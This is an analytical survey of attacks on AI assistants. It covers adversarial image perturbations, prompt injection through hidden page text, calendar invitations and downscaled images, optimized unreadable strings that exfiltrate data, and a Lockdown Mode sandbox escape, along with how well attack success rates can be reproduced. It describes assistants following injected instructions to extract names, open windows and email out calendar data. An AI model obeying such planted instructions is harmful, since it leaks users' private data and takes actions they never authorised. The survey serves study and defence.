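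A seller could also sabotage a competitor. Every model chose a $400 Apple Watch over a $280 Samsung Galaxy Watch. After the researchers altered the picture of the Apple Watch to match a toy watch made of candy, most models switched to the Samsung. (The paper's main text has "most", but one of its captions has "all".) This took changes of only 4 steps per colour value. In the portrait test, changes that small almost never made a model name the chosen person. The watch attack was probably easier because it only had to make one product look worse than the other.

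The researchers also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant. They took a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with an image of a candy watch, altered to match an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others. This was one demonstration on an edited screenshot, so it gives no success rate and doesn't show that a seller could get the same result with a real listing.

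*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Zhang and colleagues; Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used altered pictures to get prohibited images past content filters, usually successfully.

### When the attack fails or gives itself away

Visible text is the main obstacle to these attacks, because assistants read it well. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed on every model. They had to alter the whole screenshot, including the text, and even then the attack failed when they asked what the article reported about the person, which directed the model to the words. Images of medicine boxes needed changes of up to 32 steps per colour value, about 13% of the range, and the models still often mentioned the real text on the box.

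An attentive user may also notice the changes, because even at 4 or 8 steps the altered pictures can contain faint patterns, especially at high resolution. When the team started from random noise and matched it to the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a visible figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words. The changes seem to add faint traces of the target, which may be why they work on so many models.

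A long answer can also reveal the attack. When the researchers altered a picture of worn-out shoes to match Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended the worn-out shoes and mentioned Air Jordan styling. In another case, Grok warned that Tylenol was unsafe in pregnancy and then explained the dangers of Roaccutane, the drug it had perceived. Asking for a one-sentence answer removed the explanation and left the false warning. In many real cases, though, the user writes the question, not the attacker.

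Because the researchers chose their source pictures and targets by hand and sometimes raised the limit on pixel changes, their demonstrations don't show how often the attack would work on an arbitrary picture. They argue that their rates are minimums, because an attacker could test many pictures privately and publish only one that works. This argument is reasonable for a seller who can test a picture on a known assistant, but less so for an attacker who doesn't know which assistant people will use or what they will ask.

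### Stronger attacks and stricter judging

Two studies from autumn 2026 used stronger methods and randomly paired pictures with target pictures. Their broader goal was to make the assistant describe the altered picture as if it were the target. For example, the assistant might describe an altered photograph of a butterfly as a man asleep with his cats.

In September, Nie and colleagues tested ten commercial models on 1,000 pictures. Earlier attacks compared pictures using only the final output of each CLIP model. This team also used several layers just before it, after finding that these layers can resemble the vision encoders of open assistants more closely than the final layer does. They also penalized changes that worked on one CLIP model but not on another. Preparing a picture took about four minutes on one graphics card. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with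 65.5% for the best earlier method.

In October, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported results on 100 pairs of pictures. Their method covers parts of a picture, asks a model what the picture shows, and uses the answers to find the areas that matter most, where the attack then concentrates its changes. Putting these questions to the target model gave success rates of 97% on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using a free open model instead worked nearly as well, with rates of 93%, 81% and 64%.

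Both studies judged success by having the assistant describe the altered picture and the target picture. A program then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues required a score above 0.5, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy accepted 0.3. The results depend heavily on this threshold and on how much the pixels may change:

| Similarity required | Largest change per colour value | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
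|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 steps | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 16 steps | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 16 steps | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 8 steps | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 4 steps | 26% | 11% | 1% |

Three people checked 300 descriptions without seeing the scores, and their judgments agreed with the program's 93.7% of the time, which supports the 0.3 threshold. But matching the general scene is easier than matching its details. Only 22% of GPT-5's descriptions contained all three keywords assigned to the target.

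Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 pictures by hand through the vendors' websites and report a 92% success rate. This suggests that the attack survives whatever processing the websites apply. However, the same method averaged only 79% across the three models in the main test, and they don't explain how they chose the pictures they uploaded. In a separate test on 50 pictures, JPEG compression made little difference. Averaging neighbouring pixels, which blurs the picture slightly, reduced success on GPT-5 from 94% to 56%.

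The two studies disagree about which vendor's models are easiest to fool. Both tested an earlier method called M-Attack, with changes of up to 16 steps:

| Study | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 29.1% (GPT-5.4) | 38.2% (Gemini 3.1) | 42.8% (Claude 4.6) |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 96% (GPT-5) | 81% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 9% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The lower threshold might explain some of the higher rates for GPT and Gemini, but it can't explain the lower rate for Claude. Nie and colleagues' references suggest that their Claude 4.6 was also Sonnet 4.6, so a difference in model probably doesn't explain it either. The studies used different pairs of pictures and may also have used different surrogate models for this attack. A single study's rate for one product is a poor guide to how well that product resists altered pictures in general.

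Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort and found that more effort did not consistently reduce the attack's success. On GPT-5.5, success rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high effort. That difference is small, but there is no particular reason to expect reasoning that starts from a false impression to reach a true conclusion.

The newest models tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three companies have since released newer models, so the results don't show how well current models resist the attack.

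### Why rates for harmful answers are not comparable

*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for picture attacks on some of the same models, but it measured whether the models complied with harmful requests. Its dataset, released in June, contains 47,524 pairs of pictures and prompts intended to get harmful answers. The researchers prepared the pairs on six open models and sent a sample of 1,100 for each of five attack methods to commercial models. An automated classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

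The rates varied by method, from 38% to 85% on GPT-5.5 and from 15% to 78% on Claude Opus 4.8. The team warns that models often mix harmful material into a longer, mostly harmless answer, so a counted success may be only partial. They counted an empty reply as a failed attack, which favours services that block answers outright. They don't report checking the classifier's decisions against human judgments on these answers.

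These results are compatible with the finding that commands in pictures rarely transfer from one model to another, because the most successful methods in *PHANTOM* put readable text inside the picture instead of relying on small changes to its pixels. Written text doesn't depend on how a particular model stores information, so it can work on any model that reads well enough. The same is true of text that stays hidden until a service shrinks the picture. The ability to read protected assistants from some of the altered news photographs, but it also lets an attacker send them instructions.

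## Working demonstrations against assistants that read outside content

An attacker can put instructions for an assistant in web pages, emails, calendar entries and shared files, or include them as text in a picture.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the page it has just fetched as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate these parts, and vendors train models to respect them, but nothing in the computation prevents a model from acting on instructions in the page. Language models have no separation as strict as the one website developers can use to prevent SQL injection, which is to send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately.

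Explicit warnings about malicious instructions in web pages may not be enough to protect an AI agent. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that had such warnings. The researchers hid a fake user command in a page, along with a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning. The agent treated the forged reasoning as genuine and sent a private configuration file to an outside website.

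A full demonstration of data theft needs three parts:

- **A way in:** content that the attacker can write and the assistant will read.
- **An action:** something the assistant does for the attacker, such as searching the user's calendar.
- **A way out:** a channel that carries the data to the attacker.

An assistant that can't send anything out can still give its user a false summary after reading a malicious email, but it can't leak the user's other emails. Some attacks, such as deleting a meeting, do harm without sending anything out.

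### Hidden page text in Bing Chat

Microsoft's Bing Chat was a search assistant that ran on GPT-4. Users of the Edge browser could open it in a sidebar and let it read the page they were viewing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) used the sidebar to demonstrate what they described as the first examples of such attacks. They put instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's code that the browser doesn't display. The pages were on their own computers, so no one else could come across them.

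In one test, Bing Chat read hidden instructions to find out the user's real name. A researcher played a user asking about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an invented online community, with a code it said it had generated from the name. The link's address could carry the name to the attacker. The hidden instructions had not suggested any topics or methods of persuasion.

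Bing Chat's filters ended the conversation if a user typed certain prompts known to get past its rules, but the same kind of prompt worked when it came from a web page. The assistant also tended to follow the hidden instructions for the rest of the conversation, and could ask for the user's name again if they didn't give it at first. In other tests, the team made it misreport search results, slant its political answers and tell the user they had won a gift card.

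The evidence is transcripts and screenshots, without success rates. The researchers also took the role of the victim, so the name test shows that Bing Chat would ask for a name and offer the link, but not that a real journalist would click it.

Greshake and colleagues had less success with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. They could influence its suggestions by putting instructions in a comment in a software package, but the effect was much weaker inside larger programs.

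The team ran its most alarming demonstrations on assistants it had built itself with OpenAI's models and prepared content, not on commercial products. An email assistant forwarded the malicious message to everyone in the user's address book, another assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, and a third stored the malicious instructions in its memory and followed them again in a later session. None of these assistants could reach a real system.

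### An unreadable string carried to Le Chat

In *Imprompter*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for text that a model would obey but a person couldn't understand, because anyone who finds an instruction in plain English can see what it is for. They optimized the text on open models, then tried it on two commercial assistants, Mistral's Le Chat and the Chinese service ChatGLM.

Suppose c is the conversation so far, x is the attacker's string, and y is the output the attacker wants. The search tries to minimize the loss

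L(x) = −log P(y | c, x)

where P is the probability that the model writes y after reading c and x. If that probability is 1%, the loss is about 4.6, and if it is 90%, the loss is about 0.1. The wanted output changes with the conversation because it has to contain that user's details. The researchers therefore averaged the loss over many conversations, which favours a string that works on ones it hasn't seen. They gave extra weight to the fixed beginning of the output, since one wrong character there could make the attack fail.

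A token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, so the method replaces whole tokens. At each position in the string, it uses the model's internals to estimate which replacements would reduce the loss most. It tests a random selection of them, keeps the best result and repeats. The team could also bar certain replacements, such as all English words, and doing so usually made the string hard for a person to understand. The published strings mix several scripts with symbols and some English. The search extends a method by Zou and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that text optimized on open models could also get past the safety training of commercial ones.

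The attack used Le Chat's ability to display pictures from other websites. The string made the model pick out personal details from the conversation and write them into the address of a picture on the attacker's server. When the reply appeared, the user's browser requested the picture, which sent the details to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

The team tested this on 25 conversations about job, visa and other applications, with invented details in place of any that had been removed for privacy. They also tried a plain English version of the instruction:

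| Text entered into Le Chat | Replies with a working picture address | Terms sent that were personal details | Personal details captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% |
| Plain English | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% |

The last two columns count only replies with a working address. Across all 25 conversations, including those without one, the optimized string captured about 41% of the personal details and the plain instruction about 21%. The optimization helped mainly by making the model write the address correctly. The paper's abstract reports a success rate of nearly 80% for this attack on Le Chat, but that figure matches the test on the open model, where 79.8% of terms were personal details. On Le Chat, 70.4% were.

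Each conversation was tested only once because the services limited daily use. With 25 trials, a perfect score could still occur with a true failure rate of about 12%. A larger test on 98 general conversations used a different string, designed to leak keywords, which produced a working address 84.7% of the time.

On ChatGLM, one string produced a working address in 96% of conversations, but it always sent the same kind of useless term from the string itself, never a personal detail. The same string had captured some personal details on the open model, and the researchers suspected that ChatGLM was running a much larger and substantially different model. They acknowledged that the attack may not transfer to commercial models without a similar open model.

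Fu and colleagues tested whether the string could make the assistant act and send data out, but they entered it into the chat themselves and didn't test a realistic way to deliver it. An attacker would have to persuade users to paste it in, perhaps by advertising it as a useful prompt, or get the assistant to read it in a web page or email. Mistral has since stopped Le Chat from displaying images from outside websites, which blocks the route used to send the data out.

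### Calendar invitations that controlled Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent calendar invitations and emails to accounts that used Google's Gemini assistants. They put instructions to the assistants, written in ordinary language, in the invitation titles and email subject lines.

Gemini's assistants use a central model, the orchestrator, to plan each task and call on separate agents for the calendar, email, home appliances or phone. As a safeguard, agents can't start one another, and each keeps its working material private. But they return their results to the orchestrator, and the calendar agent's results include meeting titles. An instruction in a title therefore reaches the orchestrator, which can start all the other agents.

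The attack that opened a window worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming meetings.
3. The calendar agent returns the titles, including the attacker's, to the orchestrator.
4. The user says "thanks", which the instructions had named as the signal to act.
5. The orchestrator starts the home agent, which opens the window.

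In other demonstrations, Gemini turned on a boiler, deleted a meeting, and made an Android phone join a Zoom call that streamed the user's video to the attacker. To steal data, the researchers had Gemini open a web address that contained the titles of six meetings. Opening any page on the attacker's site also revealed the phone's IP address and, from that, its approximate location.

The study rates the risk of 14 scenarios. Its summary describes all 14 as demonstrated, but the text describes experiments for only 11:

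| Rating | Run in the study | Not run in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming video; stealing emails | A worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing meeting titles | Phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; turning on the boiler; turning on the lights; locating the user | |
| Medium | Promoting an investment; deleting or adding meetings; downloading a file | |
| Low | | Disinformation planted in Gemini's long-term memory |

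Nassi and colleagues argue that phishing and the worm would follow from attacks they did run. They left out the memory attack because an earlier blog post had already demonstrated it on Gemini. The study reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only 10 of the 14 threats it lists, or 71%, have that rating.

The ratings combine impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. For a typical invitation, the scores are:

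| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | A computer science graduate could do it |
| Opportunity | 3 | The attacker can act at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the victim's email address |
| Preparation | 3 | It takes less than a day |
| User's part | 2 | The victim asks a routine question |

The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 needed for "very likely". But none of the scores measures how often Gemini obeys the instructions, so "very likely" means that the attack is easy to attempt. The researchers recorded videos of successes but don't report how many attempts failed. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks the Zoom attack into stages, notes that the user's question about the calendar might not trigger the attack.

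The impact scores can also make a demonstration sound worse than it was. Stealing emails counts as critical, but the experiment sent out only one email's subject line. This still proves the channel works, and an attacker might have been able to send more through it.

The attack also depends on the user's settings and devices. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The researchers think most people keep the default setting, but they give no figures. They also note that the attacker might be a spouse, boss or colleague, whom the calendar would treat as a known sender. Opening apps worked only on Android, and opening a window requires a motorized window connected to Google Home. All the accounts belonged to the researchers. Google has since added defences.

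### Text that appears when a service shrinks a picture

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack that hides instructions in a picture. The text appears only when a service shrinks the picture before passing it to the model, so the user can't see it in the original, even by looking closely.

The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour scaling, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. Suppose a service reduces each block of 4 by 4 pixels to one pixel by keeping the one in the third row and third column. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and the attacker has darkened only that pixel:

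| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 230 | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Row 2 | 230 | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Row 3 | 230 | 230 | **20** | 230 |
| Row 4 | 230 | 230 | 230 | 230 |

The average brightness of this block is about 217, so from a normal distance it looks nearly the same as an unaltered block at 230. But the service keeps only the pixel with a brightness of 20, which is almost black. The attacker can draw dark letters on a light background in the small picture by choosing which blocks to alter, changing at most one pixel in 16 of the original. If the service had averaged all 16 pixels instead, the letters would be very faint, at 217 against a background of 230.

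Services also use bilinear and bicubic scaling, which blend neighbouring pixels. Bicubic scaling calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some of them more weight, so an attacker can change the ones with the most weight. Trail of Bits did this in the dark areas of a picture. Shrinking the picture turned the background there red but left the letters black, which made them readable.

The attacker has to know which method the service uses, and software libraries implement the same method differently. The company worked this out by submitting test pictures, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and looking at the distortions.

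Quiring and colleagues analysed image-scaling attacks in 2020, and Trail of Bits refers readers to their work for a fuller explanation. Earlier attacks of this kind mainly targeted vision systems that required images of a fixed size. When attackers use the technique to give an assistant instructions, the model receives ordinary text, so the attack avoids the transfer problems of pixel-level changes.

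Trail of Bits reports that the attack worked on:

- Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for use from a computer's command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's service for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's website
- Gemini's API, used through a command-line program called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

The fullest demonstration was on Gemini CLI. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture containing hidden text, with instructions to take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker. The assistant did this through Zapier, a service that connects applications.

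Gemini CLI acted without asking for confirmation because Trail of Bits had connected it to Zapier using Zapier's default configuration. That configuration set "trust" to "True" in Gemini CLI's settings file, which approved every Zapier action in advance. The attack therefore worked on a setup that a real user could easily have, but not on every copy of Gemini CLI. A confirmation request would have given the user a chance to notice the unexpected email.

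Trail of Bits doesn't describe a comparable theft on every other service, so the list is stronger evidence that hidden text reached their models than that an attacker could steal data from all of them. The company gives no success rates. Vertex AI Studio made the attack harder to notice by showing users the original picture instead of the smaller version the model received. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the version the model will receive.

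### A way out of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Vendors can't reliably stop a model from obeying text it reads, but they can try to stop it from sending data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that does this. OpenAI offered it to organizations in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June. It turns off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to outside systems, including live web access, pictures in replies and file downloads. ChatGPT can still read stored copies of web pages, but no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

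According to OpenAI's help page, the setting doesn't keep malicious instructions out of the content ChatGPT reads. It is meant to stop data from leaving afterwards. In June, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) approved of the design because it relies on fixed rules rather than another AI system that an attacker might also fool. He added that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT lacks robust protection against determined data theft when the setting is off.

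The security company Check Point found a way to extract a user's chats from ChatGPT that Lockdown Mode did not block. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the flaw was in a feature that displays HTML code as a working web page inside the chat. Because such a page can run programs, ChatGPT confined it to a sandbox, a restricted area that blocked access to the user's stored data and required permission before the page contacted other sites.

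ChatGPT also intercepted the page's attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox still allowed popups and let them run without its restrictions. Check Point placed a second frame inside the page, with its own popup function that ChatGPT did not intercept. A popup opened this way could send the conversation to an attacker or show the user a fake ChatGPT update containing malware.

The attack could start from a crafted prompt, a customized version of ChatGPT (called a GPT) or a shared chat. In the desktop app, data could be sent out without the user clicking anything. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, a popup could appear without any action by the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and the details became public on 5 November.

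The flaw was in ordinary web software, and attackers could exploit it without the model making a mistake about whose instructions to follow. It is therefore weaker evidence about prompt injection than the Gemini attacks, but good evidence of how hard it is to block every route by which data can leave. Check Point Research had found another such route earlier in the year. Its *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a hidden connection to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. A single malicious prompt could leak a user's messages and uploaded files through it.

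### How much one success proves

The demonstrations used different combinations of the three parts:

| Target | Way in | Action | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Hidden text on an open web page | Asking for the user's name | A link the user had to click |
| Le Chat | A string the researchers typed in | Picking out personal details | A picture address that loaded automatically |
| Gemini on Android | A calendar invitation or email | Collecting meeting titles or an email subject | A web address opened on the phone |
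| Gemini CLI | Text in a shrunken picture | Reading the calendar | An email sent through Zapier |
| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | A crafted prompt, GPT or shared chat | Displaying a web page | A popup outside the sandbox |

A single success proves that the tested parts of an attack worked together in a real product under the test's conditions. The Gemini test covered the whole path from a stranger's invitation to the stolen data, while the Le Chat test covered only what happened after the string had reached the assistant. Either result refutes a claim that the product's safeguards always stop the attack, but neither measures a user's chance of becoming a victim.

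The likelihood of success depends on several conditions that must all hold. The demonstrations did not measure how often each one does, so the following numbers are invented. If a malicious invitation appears automatically in 80% of calendars, 10% of those users ask Gemini about their meetings before the event, and Gemini follows the invitation's instructions half the time, the attack would succeed against 4% of recipients. An attacker could still profit from that rate, since sending more invitations costs almost nothing.

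How often these attacks succeed also depends on the model's version and the wording of the attack. In tests described in *Gemini 2.5*, Google used automated methods to write malicious instructions. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more resistant than Gemini 1.5 Flash to gradually more persuasive wording and to searches for effective random tokens. But attacks that used creative scenarios such as role-play succeeded 16.2% more often against it, from a rate that was already very high. The smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did better on some tests, but Google thinks this was probably because it was less capable rather than better protected.

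The demonstrations also don't show how often criminals use these attacks. Nassi and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that few such cases had come to light, and gave this as one reason companies underestimated the risk. At launch, OpenAI said most users didn't need Lockdown Mode, which it intended for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organizations. That was a vendor's judgment, and no count of attacks supported it. Victims' reports are unlikely to provide a count, because someone whose browser has just loaded an attacker's picture may notice only a slightly odd reply.

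## Whether an attack can be repeated after the product changes

The attacks in the earlier sections worked on particular products in particular months. Someone who retries one later may be using a different system with the same name, and if the attack fails, the failure alone doesn't show why.

### What can change under one product name

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) counts document retrieval, memory, monitoring and human operators as parts of a production system, along with the model, filters and tools. A vendor can change any of these without renaming the product.

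The vendor may switch to a new snapshot, add a filter or remove a feature, as Mistral did when it stopped Le Chat from displaying images from outside websites. System prompts can also change against the vendor's wishes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or a bad update changed Grok's system prompt on X.

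Routing can also affect whether an attack can be repeated, because a large service runs copies of a model on different machines. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anyone testing an attack in those weeks could have got an unusual result even though the model hadn't changed.

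When a model samples its next token, the probability of a token with logit z is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called temperature. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, it is about 7 times as likely at a temperature of 1 and about 55 times as likely at 0.5. An attack that needs an unlikely token may therefore stop working if the default temperature falls.

Even identical requests with identical settings can get different results. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the logits. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in 2025, and the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages.

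### Why a repeat can fail

An attack may fail in a later test because the vendor repaired the flaw, because an update made for another reason broke the attack, or because the test used a different snapshot. An attack that works only some of the time may also fail by chance.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found large differences between OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. For one task, they told the models to think step by step and decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

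The June version of GPT-4 no longer wrote out the steps. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4, and it called almost every number composite. Half the numbers were composite, so giving that answer every time would score about 50%. The drop in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4's arithmetic, but it shows that an instruction that worked in March no longer had the same effect in June. An attack that depends on an elaborate instruction could fail for the same reason, even if no one at OpenAI had tried to block it.

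Sometimes the original result was wrong. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4's safety training and found that the model's full answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

A repeated attack may also have a different target. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized the code and notes in a public collection of software flaws. They gave seven models the first halves of 100 commit messages, which are programmers' notes on code changes, and none of the models could complete any. They then borrowed the idea of fine-tuning from the attack on ChatGPT and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 full messages, but it still reproduced none. The team found no trace of the projects behind the messages in the web crawls listed for GPT-3, so the messages may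 never have been in the model's original training data. The result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed memorization.

### How many failures are enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If an attack used to succeed 20% of the time and still does, the chance of ten straight failures is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so ten failures are weak evidence that anything has changed. It takes 14 straight failures to bring the chance below 5%, a common threshold.

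Rarer successes need far more attempts:

| Earlier success rate | Chance of ten failures if nothing changed | Failures needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the success rate after a run of failures. For 60 failures, setting (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. If the true rate were higher than that, 60 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A rate of 4% would still be possible, and that may be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times.

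The earlier rate is usually uncertain as well. Suppose the 20% came from two successes in ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 56%, and at 2.5%, ten new attempts would all fail more than three-quarters of the time. Comparing the two sets of attempts directly is better. If nothing changed, the two successes were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 20 attempts. The chance that both fell in the first ten is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%, so the ten failures are hardly evidence of a change.

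Published rates may also be higher than a repeat would achieve. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, mostly reported the run that recovered the most text from each book. Repeating the attack exactly would usually recover less, even from the same model snapshot.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful if someone sends the same prompt 60 times in an afternoon. A single filter or faulty server could stop all 60. Attempts spread over several days and accounts are better evidence, but they test only the published exploit, not the vulnerability behind it. A single success, if the researchers judge it properly, shows that the attack can still work.

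### Attack success across OpenAI's snapshots

Many security papers don't identify the model well enough for a proper repeat. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences, all published in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls:

- training data from the internet that nobody checked for tampering
- labels written by a language model and not validated
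- test data that leaked into training
- training on text generated by other models
- reliance on features unrelated to the task
- inputs cut short because they exceeded the model's limit
- results that depend on the wording of one prompt
- conclusions about models that the researchers had not tested
- models described too vaguely to identify

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall, and they discussed only 15.7% of the cases the reviewers found. The most common pitfall was a vague description of the model, which affected 53 papers (73.6%) throughout and nine more in part. None of those papers discussed it. Many of the papers used language models for tasks such as finding software bugs, so these figures are not specific to attacks on AI. The team avoided naming which papers had which pitfalls, so readers can't check individual verdicts.

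To measure how much the snapshot matters, the team put a secret key in each model's system prompt and told the model to keep it confidential. They then tried to extract the key using 16 types of attack, with about 1,000 attempts per snapshot:

| Model | Snapshot | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1106 | 4.63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0125 | 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 0314 | 9.56% |
| GPT-4 | 0613 | 8.05% |
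| GPT-4 Turbo | 1106-preview | 1.81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0125-preview | 2.13% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2024-04-09 | 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 2024-05-13 | 1.01% |
| GPT-4o | 2024-08-06 | 0.10% |
| GPT-4o | 2024-11-20 | 0.20% |

The attacks worked more than three times as often on the later GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot as on the earlier one, a difference far too large to be chance. A newer snapshot can therefore be easier to attack. Confusion between these two snapshots left the published estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension unsettled.

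GPT-4o's drop from about ten successes to one or two is probably real. The differences among GPT-4 snapshots and among GPT-4 Turbo snapshots are small enough to be due to chance. Each rate is an average over 16 types of attack, so one type may have stopped working while another became more effective.

The model that judges an attack can change as well. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published hate-speech detector whose paper had said only that it used GPT-4. The detector caught 82% of the hateful posts with one GPT-4 snapshot and 41% with a later preview version. If researchers use a hosted model to decide whether an answer is harmful, the measured success rate can change even if the attacked model doesn't. Souly and colleagues warn about this and offer a small judging model that researchers can run locally.

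### How outsiders detect silent changes

A dated snapshot name is useful only if the vendor keeps that snapshot fixed. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou et al., 2025) cites OpenAI's promise not to change such snapshots in ways that affect their outputs, and notes that nobody had shown how well OpenAI keeps that promise. Outsiders can test such promises by comparing a snapshot's outputs over time.

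Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set might come from weights that the developer has published and the other from a company that sells access to the model. For a closed model, both sets come from the API, at different times. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is

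average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose a model replied "Yes it is" and "Yes it was" last month, and "No it is" and "No it was" today. The two replies in each set have the same word in two positions. If each reply from last month is paired with each from today, two of the four pairs match in two positions and the other two match in one, for an average of 1.5. The statistic is 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5) = 1. It would average about zero if both sets came from the same model.

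The researchers can test whether a difference could be due to chance by shuffling the replies between the two sets many times and recalculating the statistic each time. If the original split gives a larger value than almost all the shuffled ones, the sets probably come from different systems.

In simulations averaging ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores weights with fewer digits to save money. The test was much worse at detecting the mildest quantization.

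In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (services that each offer a particular model) from nine companies selling Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's versions was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each test cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team says it did not share the work with any provider before publishing it.

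Researchers who use a reseller may also not be testing the official model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and used *Model Equality Testing* as one of its checks. The models that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from the official versions on two sets of test questions. A failed attack on such a service may not show whether the attack works on OpenAI's model. A service that passes the checks may still differ from the official version on other prompts.

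Log-probability tracking is cheaper. Using the same one-letter prompt each time, Chauvin and colleagues calculate how far the average log-probabilities of the possible first tokens have moved:

S = the average over tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|

If one token's mean moves from −0.10 to −0.30 and another's from −2.50 to −1.70, the differences are 0.20 and 0.80, so S is 0.50. The laboratory tests again used shuffling to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The subspace of a model's logits, described earlier, can also serve as a fingerprint but costs much more to collect.

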